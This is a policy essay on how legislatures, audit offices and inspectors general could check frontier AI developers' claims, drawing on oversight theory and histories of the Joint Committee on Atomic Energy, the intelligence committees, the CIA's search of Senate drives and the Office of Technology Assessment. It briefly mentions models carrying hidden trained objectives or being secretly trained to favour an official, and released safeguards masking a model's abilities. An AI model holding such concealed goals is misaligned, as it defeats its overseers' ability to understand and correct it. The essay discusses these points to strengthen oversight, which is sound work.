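# Giving Legislatures and Inspectors Technical Parity with Frontier AI Developers

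## What technical parity would mean, and who lacks it

Technical parity means that the bodies overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) developers and government agencies can check for themselves what those developers and agencies claim about an AI model. To do this, they need access to the model, information about how its developer built and tested it, staff who know how to test it again, and enough computing power. The issue arises mostly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Only a few companies train such models, and under a 2026 executive order parts of the US government can use some of them before the public can. Legislatures often lack both access and capacity, according to *Policy ideas to ensure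 responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organization Forethought.

### Who answers to whom

Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models. The best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A developer answers to its board and investors, and to a government only as far as laws or contracts require. It also knows far more about its models than anyone else does. It holds the training data, the results of its own tests and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

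Some governments have set up bodies inside the executive branch to test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI answers to the commerce secretary and ultimately to the president, and UK AISI answers to a minister. A legislator who wants to know more than these bodies publish has to ask the executive.

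In the US Congress, oversight falls mainly to committees, which write bills, hold hearings and question officials. Their members answer to their chamber and their voters, and few arrive as specialists. According to *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, by the political scientist Amy Zegart, Congress can draw on what members already know from their districts, what they learn by serving for years on one committee, and staff. The staff include offices outside the committees that also answer to Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers legislators' questions without taking any party's side, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits how executive agencies spend money and run programs.

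An inspector general (IG) works inside an executive agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 IGs. The president appoints those in the large departments, with the Senate's consent, while the heads of most smaller bodies appoint their own. An IG normally oversees the programs and operations of one agency. The IG of a department that buys a frontier model can therefore investigate how the department uses it, but has no general authority over the company that trained it.

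### Using a model and examining a model

Parity can mean two quite different things. One is parity of use, where the overseer works with models as capable as those the overseen party has. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes what this might offer Congress. Members have little time and small staffs, and the agencies mostly control the records on which oversight depends. If Congress could load a major regulation and its whole record into an AI system and question it, legislators might judge the substance of the agency's decision, where today they often check only that the agency followed the required steps. People disagree about whether the branches of government should share AI capabilities in this way.

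Parity of examination requires the ability to study a model well enough to test a claim about it. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues call frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts verify a developer's safety and security claims using information the developer does not publish. They think publication alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expert judgment to interpret. Companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a test, or enough information for a reader to tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld.

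An overseer can easily have parity of use without parity of examination. A committee with a subscription to the newest public model can draft questions and summarize testimony as well as any agency using the same product, but it still has no good way to find out whether the model has a hidden objective, a goal trained into it that its users don't know about. Conversely, an audit office might examine a model in detail and then write up its findings with ten-year-old software. The two kinds of parity are partly connected, because an overseer who uses a model to read an agency's records needs some reason to trust the results. If the only reason is the developer's word, the overseer now depends on the company instead of the agency.

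### How much of a model an overseer can see

Testers classify access by how much of the model they can reach. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, a tester can also inspect the weights and internal computations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further and see what changes, as part of white-box access. The paper places grey-box access between the two, where a tester can see some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words.

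*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system rather than the developer's description of it. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and Charnock and colleagues argue that this limits how confident evaluators can be in their results, especially when they find nothing.

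*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, sorts investigators by the material they can access. The model's owner is typically the white-box investigator, and outside regulators typically have only black-box access unless the owner cooperates. The paper uses "grey-box" differently from Charnock and colleagues, to mean access to records of a model's use, such as logs, instructions given to the model and traces of its actions, but not to its internals. Organizations that have deployed someone else's model are the typical holders of these records. An IG whose agency runs a commercial model could be in this position, and might be able to reconstruct what the model did on a given day but not explain why, or predict what it would do under other instructions.

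### Why one part is no use without the others

Suppose a developer tells a Senate committee that its new model cannot break into hospital computer networks, and the committee asks GAO to check.

The auditors ask the public version to attack a test network, and it refuses. This tells them very little, because the model may be incapable of the attack, it may be capable but trained to decline, or a separate filter may have stopped the request. Charnock and colleagues observe that the safeguards on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that testers get a better idea of the upper limit of its abilities from a version that does not refuse, with the filters switched off.

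If the developer supplies that version and the attack now fails, the auditors need to know how the company tested the model before they can interpret the failure. If the company's testers gave the model hacking tools or trained it further to hack, and the auditors did neither, the two tests measured different things.

Someone also has to design the test and notice when it goes wrong, since a badly built test can make a capable model look harmless. People who can do this are scarce and expensive. The AI news site Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that AI companies offer salaries and stock that Congress could not match. The British government exempted UK AISI from the usual civil service pay limits to compete for them.

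Computing power is the easiest part of parity to forget. If a model succeeds at a task in one out of 200 independent attempts, an auditor who runs 20 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no success. After 1,000 attempts, that chance falls below one percent. Somebody has to pay for those attempts, and for the machines if the auditors run the model themselves. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on how often a tester may query the model can also make the statistics unreliable.

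The other parts are also insufficient on their own. Skilled auditors with ample computing power but no access can only read what the company has written. An office that obtained the weights but had nobody who understood them would only have created a security risk. Charnock and colleagues also treat time separately. Outside evaluators have had anywhere from no time before a model's release to more than 20 business days, and too little time can prevent adequate testing even when a tester has everything else.

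### The problem of delegation

Legislatures had to oversee people who knew more than they did long before frontier AI existed. They pass laws and leave agencies to carry them out, and the agencies come to know things the legislators do not. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, call this hidden knowledge. In their analysis, a legislator can learn about an agency's work by monitoring it directly, relying on the agency's own report, or listening to a knowledgeable third party. Direct monitoring takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save. The agency may not want to share what it knows, and the third party may have its own reasons to mislead.

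In their formal model, a legislature chooses between an agency's proposal and the existing policy. Both options and the legislature's ideal policy are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the legislature prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. But it may not know where the proposal lies. If its ideal is 0.3 and the existing policy is 0.6, a proposal at 0.4 would be an improvement, while one at 0.95 would be much worse than the existing policy. A legislature that cannot tell which it has been offered gains little from its power to reject proposals. It can safely rely on an informant whose own ideal is near 0.3. An informant at 0.9, however, has a motive to mislead it in both cases, preferring the existing policy to 0.4 and 0.95 to the existing policy. The legislature therefore needs to know the informant's incentives, and it can sometimes improve them, for instance by penalizing lies.

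Lupia and McCubbins concluded that delegation amounts to abdication only when the agency hides so much that legislators cannot tell helpful actions from harmful ones, and they thought Congress had ample means of preventing that. Frontier AI strains each of those means. Direct monitoring requires all four parts of technical parity. The best-informed third party is usually the developer, which has a commercial interest in what Congress concludes. According to Transformer, company-sponsored briefings already fill the gap left by Congress's lack of technical staff. And when an agency buys a model, Congress depends on the agency's account of it, while the agency may in turn depend on the developer's.

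An agency's own reports are a poor substitute for monitoring when its overseer is weak. The best evidence comes from a study of policing, *The Politics of Police Data* (Cook and Fortunato 2022), which examined how 19,095 US state, county and municipal police agencies responded to official data requests over several decades. Agencies complied more in states whose legislatures had more resources. The study also compared police reports of killings by officers with crowdsourced counts, and found systematic underreporting where legislatures had little capacity, amounting to hundreds of missing deaths a year. Well-resourced legislatures may differ from poor ones in other ways that matter, and deaths are simpler to report than an AI model's abilities. If anything, the second difference suggests that the problem would be worse with AI, since outsiders can at least count deaths that an agency leaves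 out.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The standard terms for discussing how much of this a legislature should try to find out for itself come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984). In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to detect violations of its goals and discourage them by its presence. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it acts when a complaint arrives. McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mostly on fire alarms, but the balance may have shifted since. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson 2003) cites later data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach in which patrols had overtaken alarms, at least in domestic policy.

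There is a good case for relying on alarms, meaning complaints from outsiders. Cameron and Gordon (2021) explain in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that somebody else does the work of gathering the information, and that officials who expect an alarm may behave better in advance. The argument also applies to AI models that anyone can use. Once a company has released a model, researchers, journalists, rival firms and ordinary customers can all test it. Congress could leave the testing to them and reserve its own staff for the cases they bring. It would then need a reliable way of hearing complaints rather than technical parity.

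Cameron and Gordon qualify this argument because the people who raise alarms have their own interests. They cite the economist Canice Prendergast's work on agencies that hand out benefits. People complain when an agency denies them a benefit, but not when it grants one they shouldn't have received. The same asymmetry seems likely with AI models. A user who is wrongly refused help will protest, but one who gets improper help with a cyberattack has good reason to say nothing.

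A deeper difficulty is that outsiders cannot raise an alarm about something they cannot see. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) makes this point about the intelligence agencies. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Grossman and Simon that "Intelligence is a black box". He contrasted it with the poor conditions at the Walter Reed military hospital, which *Washington Post* reporters had exposed. An article in War on the Rocks notes that watchdog groups, lobbyists and journalists support congressional committees in most fields. Almost no outsiders have the access to do this in intelligence.

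A frontier model can be out of sight in the same way. Before release, only the developer and those it admits can test it. If a government agency then uses it for classified work, the public cannot observe that use. The developer may not be able to either, because government contracts often require companies to retain no data, according to Forethought. Fire-alarm oversight still works fairly well for faults that appear in public products, and employees can raise an alarm about other faults. Grossman and Simon's own example is the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping, which came under wide scrutiny after *The New York Times* revealed it.

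But an alarm from an employee has to be checked. Cameron and Gordon, writing about elections, argue that alarms from challengers inform voters only when voters can verify them with almost no effort, and that otherwise the accused can dismiss them as fake. A committee would face much the same problem if an engineer told it that a model had been secretly trained to favor one official. Without its own experts to examine the model, the committee would have only the engineer's word against the company's.

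## Secret briefings for legislators, from atomic energy in 1946 to the intelligence committees

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American nuclear program from 1946 to 1977, had enough staff, records and legal power to check claims about a secret technology independently. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) covers the committee's history and whether it would be a good model for overseeing intelligence. The congressional intelligence committees have had the same basic right to information since the 1970s but have often gained much less from it.

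### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

During the Second World War, most members of Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing it. The money was spread across the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of four committees approved it for the rest of Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced this arrangement with a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the nuclear program and a joint committee to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from either chamber could belong to the same party. It was small partly for secrecy. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had argued in 1945 that the executive branch would more readily trust a small committee with atomic secrets.

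The act required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. This is stronger than a right to ask questions, because a legislator who doesn't know that a project exists can't ask about it. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and ordered every other agency to answer the committee's requests on the subject. Senator Stuart Symington's experience suggests that the committee learned things other committees did not. He served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. The military also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it had stationed them overseas. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

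The committee had staff who could follow up on what it heard. A 1946 law limited most committees to four professional and six clerical staff, but the Joint Committee averaged about 20 staff, set their pay, and could hire whatever experts and technicians it thought necessary. A handbook by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) lists two technical consultants, one of them a retired Air Force colonel, and a consultant from GAO. The AEC sent the committee a classified progress report every six months. The committee's staff also talked to their AEC counterparts daily, visited laboratories and other nuclear sites, and checked many of the reported items directly. The committee kept its secrets in its own offices, which had vaults, soundproofing and an armed guard, and the FBI investigated each staff member.

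The committee could also act on what it knew. It received all bills on atomic energy, and was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send legislation to both chambers. From 1951 the AEC had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait before carrying them out, so the committee heard about many decisions while it could still change them. The first such rule required the AEC to wait 30 days before sharing restricted data with another country. From 1963 the committee reviewed the AEC's whole budget. Its senators used confirmation hearings to influence the AEC, and approved John McCone as its head only after he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how to run the agency. A modern committee would have somewhat less leverage, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by resolution alone.

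These powers were not enough on their own. The committee had most of them in 1947 but was fairly passive until late 1949. When Lewis Strauss chaired the AEC in the 1950s, he withheld some information from the committee because he was also a confidential adviser to the president, although the duty to inform had no exception for that. Committee members fought him over this for years, and he eventually declined a second term.

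### How the committee became a promoter

A staff that can investigate an agency can also pursue its own aims. *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2019), describes how this happened in 1952. William Borden, the committee's chief of staff, believed that the AEC, and above all its adviser J. Robert Oppenheimer, had held back the hydrogen bomb. He and his assistants collected meeting records, reports and secret patent applications, and turned them into a 91-page top-secret history meant to prove it. They chose the physicist John Wheeler to check the most technical part. Wheeler ran a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton and was angry at the same people they were. In January 1953 they sent him a six-page extract explaining how the bomb worked. He lost it on an overnight train to Washington, and the FBI never found it.

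Two successive chairmen had apparently approved the project, but the committee's other 16 members seem not to have known that the history existed. They learned of it after a furious President Eisenhower took one of them aside at a social event. The committee then dismissed Borden. Its members had relied on their staff to oversee the AEC without supervising that staff. Wheeler understood the hydrogen bomb as well as almost anyone, but he was hardly independent, since he worked on the program and had taken sides in the dispute. In a field that secret, nearly everybody competent to advise the committee had a stake in the advice.

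By the 1970s critics objected more broadly that the committee promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee. Common Cause, a public advocacy group that was campaigning against the committee, called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976. The committee's own handbook partly supports the charge. Under the heading of policy and review, the handbook describes how the committee "expedited and supported" the hydrogen bomb, naval nuclear propulsion and a new type of reactor. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, had complained in 1960 that he sometimes could not tell which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC.

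For much of the 1950s the committee was more enthusiastic about the nuclear program than the AEC and pressed the cautious agency to expand faster, so the agency had not simply captured its overseers. The committee knew enough to question the program, but for most of its existence it didn't want to. This probably helped it get information, since an agency has less reason to hide things from an ally. The quarrel with Strauss suggests that a hostile committee with the same legal rights might not have learned as much.

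Few members of Congress outside the committee knew much about nuclear matters, and Congress almost always followed the committee when the committee's members agreed. According to a 1974 White House memorandum in the Ford Library, many members of Congress felt inadequately informed, and the committee backed a bill that would require it to report to Congress every year. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and gave the right to be "fully and currently informed" to the ordinary committees that dealt with energy and nuclear regulation.

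### The intelligence committees and the Gang of Eight

By then two other committees had the same right. A Senate investigation led by Frank Church in 1975 and 1976 had exposed CIA assassination plans and intelligence agencies' surveillance of Americans. The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, and the House created its Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rules that created them repeated the phrase "fully and currently informed". Yet in 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional", so the Joint Committee's power cannot have come from the wording of the right.

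One difference is that the president can sometimes limit a briefing to fewer legislators. Under the National Security Act, the agencies must keep both full intelligence committees informed of ordinary intelligence activities, including significant failures. For covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad without the United States acknowledging its role, the president must approve each one in a written document called a finding and normally must report it to both committees before the operation begins. But if the president decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests require it, the report can go to only eight legislators, known as the Gang of Eight: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

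Congress tightened the rule in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for the restriction, and after 180 days must either give all the committees' members access to the finding or explain why not. In the meantime the other members receive a general description, so they know that a finding exists, which they might not have known before.

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, because their election gives them access to secrets, though members of the House take an oath of secrecy. Their staff must pass a background investigation to get a clearance. A clearance is not enough for the most sensitive programs, because the executive branch controls a separate list of who may know about each one. An agency can therefore keep a committee's experts out of a briefing by leaving them off the list, without questioning their trustworthiness. Members and cleared staff read and discuss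 this material in secure rooms protected against eavesdropping. Both committees have their own rooms and can keep some documents there, but they have to go to the agency to see others.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On July 17, 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, met Vice President Dick Cheney for a briefing on a secret program in which the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting, without warrants, the international calls and emails of people in the United States. The program had been running for well over a year. Rockefeller had held his post since January, but according to UPI (2005), his staff said this was the first he had heard of the program.

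Rockefeller wrote to Cheney the same day. He wrote the letter by hand because he could not tell even a typist about the program, according to the Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*. In the text quoted by Media Matters (2006), he wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Because the security rules kept him from consulting staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". Talking Points Memo reports that he was also not allowed to discuss the briefing with the other senators on his committee. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. In a passage of his book *State of War* quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

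To evaluate the program, Rockefeller would have needed to know how the NSA chose which calls to intercept, how often it intercepted purely domestic ones by mistake, and whether the existing warrant system could have handled the surveillance. The first two questions are technical and the third is partly legal.

The rule about eight leaders did not clearly apply to the NSA program. It covers covert action, and critics argued that the program was intelligence collection, which should have been reported to both full committees. The briefings were too restricted to allow oversight, but when the program became public in December 2005, President Bush and his advisers cited them as evidence that Congress had reviewed it. CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* reported that some of the Democrats who had been briefed denied ever approving it.

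The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, said he was "puzzled" by Rockefeller's letter and disputed that Rockefeller had deep concerns at the time. The letter's date is fairly good evidence that Rockefeller had concerns, but it doesn't show whether he pressed them as hard as he could have.

### The Senate study and the CIA's computers

The Senate committee's study of CIA interrogation began in much the same way. The CIA started its detention and interrogation program in 2002 and for four years briefed only the committee's chair and vice chair. The other members learned of the program in September 2006, a few hours before President Bush announced it publicly. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who later chaired the committee, gave this history in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2014).

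The committee made its first real progress after *The New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some interrogations. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, assured the committee that written cables described the same events, and offered to let members or staff read them. Two staff members spent many months of nights and weekends reading the cables. They found that the interrogations and the prisoners' conditions were far harsher than the CIA had told the committee in years of briefings.

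In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation. It wanted the CIA to deliver the documents to the committee's offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, offered instead to make them available in a CIA building in northern Virginia, on a network that the CIA would own and run. Feinstein and the committee's vice chairman accepted, on condition that the committee had a separate drive. Within the CIA, only information technology staff would have access to the drive, and they could not share what they saw without the committee's permission.

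The CIA hired contractors to read every page several times before releasing it, which Feinstein considered slow and unnecessary. The documents eventually totaled 6.2 million pages, with no index. The Senate staff asked for a search tool and worked through the documents. In 2010 they noticed that some were missing. CIA employees had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May. By Feinstein's account, CIA personnel first denied this, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA apologized.

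The worst dispute was over documents that the staff found with the search tool. CIA employees had been summarizing the same records for Panetta, and copies of their summaries were on the Senate's side of the network. According to Feinstein, the summaries acknowledged significant wrongdoing. The CIA's official response to the committee's study, sent in 2013, disputed some of the same points. Committee staff took a printed portion of the summaries to a Senate safe, and Feinstein asked the CIA for the complete version. In January 2014, CIA officials who suspected that the staff had improperly obtained the documents searched the committee's drive.

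The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found that two CIA lawyers and three technology staff had improperly entered the Senate majority staff's drives or caused others to do so. The three technology staff had shown a "lack of candor" in interviews. CIA security officers had also run a keyword search on all of the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The director had already ordered a halt, but the officers didn't know about it. The CIA had reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, an accusation that the inspector general found rested on inaccurate information and had no factual support. He did not examine the Senate staff's own conduct. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation into either the CIA's search or the accusation against the staff.

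The seriousness of the intrusion depends partly on what the two sides had agreed, and they had never signed anything. The full report, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), concluded from letters between Panetta and Feinstein that there was a "common understanding" that the drive would be closed to everyone at the CIA except administrators maintaining the network. But each time the Senate staff logged in, they clicked past a warning that the system might monitor them and that they had no expectation of privacy.

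A board appointed by the CIA's director took a milder view. Its *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) found no clear agreement on the limits of access, and noted that CIA staff had often searched the Senate's side for particular documents, sometimes because Senate staff asked them to. The board thought reading the emails was inappropriate, but counted only five, none of any substance. The inspector general's conclusions seem more reliable, since the board answered to a director who was himself a witness. But the board had a point about the lack of written rules, since none of the documents it reviewed explained what to do about a suspected security breach.

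The CIA's ownership of the network probably had legal consequences too. A Senate aide told PBS that no one was criminally charged partly because the committee's computers were on a CIA network subject to CIA monitoring. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies' own watchdog, Christopher Fox, described a similar dependence. In *Statement for the Record* (2026), he told the House committee that his office cannot look "directly under the hood" because the agencies control access to their systems, staff and records.

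Despite all this, the investigation succeeded where the briefings had not. In December 2014 the committee published a 500-page summary, backed by a classified report of 6,700 pages. Feinstein (2014) told the Senate in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study* that the review had taken five and a half years.

### The British committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house then appoints its own members. They choose their own chair, and ministers cannot serve. British law has no equivalent of the Gang of Eight rule, so the government has no standing procedure for briefing only a few of the nine.

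In other respects the British committee is weaker than its American counterparts. A minister can refuse it information. It can generally examine only operations that have ended and are of significant national interest. The prime minister can remove passages from its reports that would harm the agencies' work. For years its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and the committee protested that this compromised its independence. It also cannot use the agencies' budgets as a bargaining tool, as an American committee can.

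The committee also investigated the mistreatment of detainees, including Britain's involvement when the United States held the prisoner. It read tens of thousands of documents, but the government would not let it question officers who had been involved at the time. It decided that it could not produce a credible full account without them, and ended the inquiry in 2018. The executive branch had set the terms of the inquiry, as it had for the Senate committee, which did not control the computers it used.

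### What makes a secret briefing useful

Staff made the biggest difference in these cases. Rockefeller, the most senior Democrat on his committee, could do very little alone, while two staff members working from cables discovered that the CIA's account was wrong. A senator may have only an hour for a briefing, but staff can spend a year on what it left out if they have notes. The Senate investigators had to leave their notes and drafts in the CIA's reading room, but the committee owned them and staff could return to them. If nobody can keep notes, members can only compare this year's briefing with what they remember of last year's. The same applies to the classified briefings that AI companies gave in 2026.

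Independent experts are harder to provide than notes, because they need clearances and their careers must not depend on the program they examine. Audit offices are an obvious source. The Joint Committee had its GAO consultant, but GAO has had only limited access to the intelligence agencies.

Overseers need enough time to read the material, and they need to start early enough to influence decisions. The Joint Committee often heard about decisions before the AEC carried them out. The Senate's full investigation of the CIA's interrogation program was thorough, but it began in 2009, as the program was ending.

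Control of the equipment seems to matter more as an inquiry gets closer to something the agency would rather not discuss. The CIA's network served the Senate staff reasonably well until they found the summaries. An overseer who tests a frontier model on its developer's servers would be in a similar position. The developer could record every question and might work out from them what the overseer suspected. A written agreement about who can see those records would help, though the overseer would still need a way to check that the developer had kept to it.

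Finally, overseers need a lawful way to act on what they learn. The 1976 resolution that created the Senate committee lets it vote to publish classified information in the public interest. If the president objects within five days, the committee can take the question to the full Senate. This would not have helped Rockefeller, who needed his colleagues' votes but was not allowed to tell them what they would be voting on. The Constitution would have protected him from prosecution for a speech on the Senate floor, but a speech would have exposed the whole program before anyone had established whether his doubts were justified. He could also have opposed the NSA's budget, but he could not have told most of his colleagues why.

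## The Office of Technology Assessment and what replaced it, 1972 to 2024

In the 1960s, Congress had few technical experts of its own outside atomic energy. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees judging a scientific program often depended on testimony from the scientists who had thought of it and would spend the money. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes both men. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and the office advised Congress until 1995. Some of its studies dealt with partly secret weapons programs, and in the best-known case it understood the program well enough to contradict the Pentagon.

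### How OTA worked

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave control of the office to a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The board appointed the director. Any committee chair could request a study, either on their own behalf or for the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board.

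The act required every executive agency to give OTA the information it asked for. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Because the board was evenly split between the parties, this took at least one vote from each. But the act barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so if it doubted an agency's test results, it had to find someone else to repeat the test.

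The best description of OTA's routine is in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), which a critic of the office wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. OTA's staff usually worked out the idea for a study with committee aides before the committee formally asked for it. They also settled most disagreements with board members' aides in advance, so the board rarely questioned a proposal at length. A small team of OTA employees then ran the study and contracted large parts of the research to universities and companies. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people met about three times to criticize the work. The panel typically included scientists, engineers, and people from industry, labor and consumer groups.

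OTA then sent the draft to government agencies, interested companies and independent experts, sometimes as many as 100 reviewers. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but it listed the main ones, with its replies, in a memo to the director and the board. The board had to approve a full report before OTA could release it. The whole process took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average.

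OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million by the time it closed. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 for most of the agency's last decade, but temporary employees and contractors brought the total to about 200. OTA is usually said to have produced about 750 publications, a count that includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings. Warner counted 15 to 20 full reports a year.

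A full OTA report set out several options for Congress, with arguments for and against each, and recommended none. The National Academies, a private body of eminent scientists that also advises the government, generally try to agree on a recommendation. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, thought that many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do. According to Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan if Congress Hadn't Shut*, members on opposite sides of an issue could use the same OTA report to argue their case. But a report that recommends nothing is easy to put aside. In 1979, Senator Jim Sasser, who oversaw OTA's budget, passed on his colleagues' complaint that most of its studies ended up in a warehouse.

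### The first missile-defense paper

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with weapons in space and on the ground. OTA expected Congress to ask about SDI and hired a former employee, Ashton Carter of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could destroy the missiles.

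Carter and Peter Sharfman, who managed OTA's security studies, held clearances that let them attend briefings on the designs of particular nuclear weapons. According to Warner, no legislator's personal aides had clearances that high, and very few committee staff did. Carter spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory learning about its work on an X-ray laser. His paper came out in April 1984. OTA's director, John Gibbons, read long passages of it to a Senate committee, including the conclusion that the prospect of success was "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it.

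Carter's paper had gone through almost none of OTA's usual checks. As a background paper, it did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, and the director could spend up to $30,000 without asking. Carter and Sharfman had shown a draft to an Army official, who warned them that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the SDI office. They published it without asking the SDI office for clearance, and apparently without consulting the Energy Department.

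The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing numerous errors. Gibbons had three outside analysts review it. They commended the paper and advised him to keep it in print. Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defense. Commentators then treated the paper as OTA's official judgment, although the board had never reviewed it. OTA and the Pentagon began drafting a standard procedure for clearing future publications.

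### Getting data from the CIA

The House Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees had asked OTA in March 1984 for a much broader study. To carry it out, OTA needed to know how the Soviet Union might respond to an American defense, so it asked the CIA.

The letters and memos in the CIA's *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* (1984) show how slowly OTA got access to classified material. Its analysts needed special clearances, and in August two of them were still waiting. CIA analysts gave OTA a two-hour briefing that month and another in September, the second at a level more restricted than top secret. OTA also asked for three CIA reports, which the agency withheld until it had approved OTA's storage for them. In November OTA asked for six publications, including two National Intelligence Estimates, which present the combined judgment of the intelligence agencies.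 A CIA official noted that the agency had no fixed guidelines for dealing with OTA, GAO or CRS and decided case by case. The official wrote that if the agency turned OTA down, it "should have a respectable rationale".

The CIA turned OTA down, and Sharfman protested. According to the CIA's *Requests from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for Briefing and Publications* (1984), the agency had been advised that the law he cited did not require it to comply. It had apparently let him read similar material in 1980 for a study of where to base the MX missile, but none of the dozen or so officials asked could remember the details. The memo offered three choices. The agency could refuse again on grounds of tightened security, provide some or all of the publications, or leave the letter unanswered and see whether he kept pushing.

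So OTA still had to negotiate over each document, even though an act of Congress ordered agencies to give it information. The board could have issued a subpoena, but that would have been drastic for an office that needed the CIA's goodwill for its next briefing. In 1980 OTA had received its clearances after the board's chairman, Morris Udall, appealed to the CIA's director.

The CIA also reviewed OTA's drafts for secrets. In September 1984 an OTA analyst submitted two paragraphs on satellites for a public memorandum, built around quotations from a published article and an open Senate hearing. The CIA replied in its *Letter to Michael B. Callaham (Sanitized)* (1984) that the last sentence of the first paragraph should be secret. That sentence dealt with how small an object American satellites could photograph, and came from an article that Representative Les Aspin had published in *Scientific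 American* in 1979. The CIA may have worried that an official publication would seem to confirm Aspin's figure, although the figure had been available to Soviet analysts for five years.

### What OTA concluded about missile defense

In a 1985 budget law, Congress asked OTA for another study, in classified and unclassified versions. In the accompanying report, lawmakers told OTA to examine whether the software could work. By then the Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) had settled on a fairly specific design, so OTA had something definite to check. OTA published the study as *SDI* (1988).

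The report's advisory panel of 18 included people from weapons laboratories and large defense contractors, as well as university physicists and computer scientists. One member had become chief scientist of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) by the time the report came out. SDIO's chief scientist also had a standing invitation to observe the panel.

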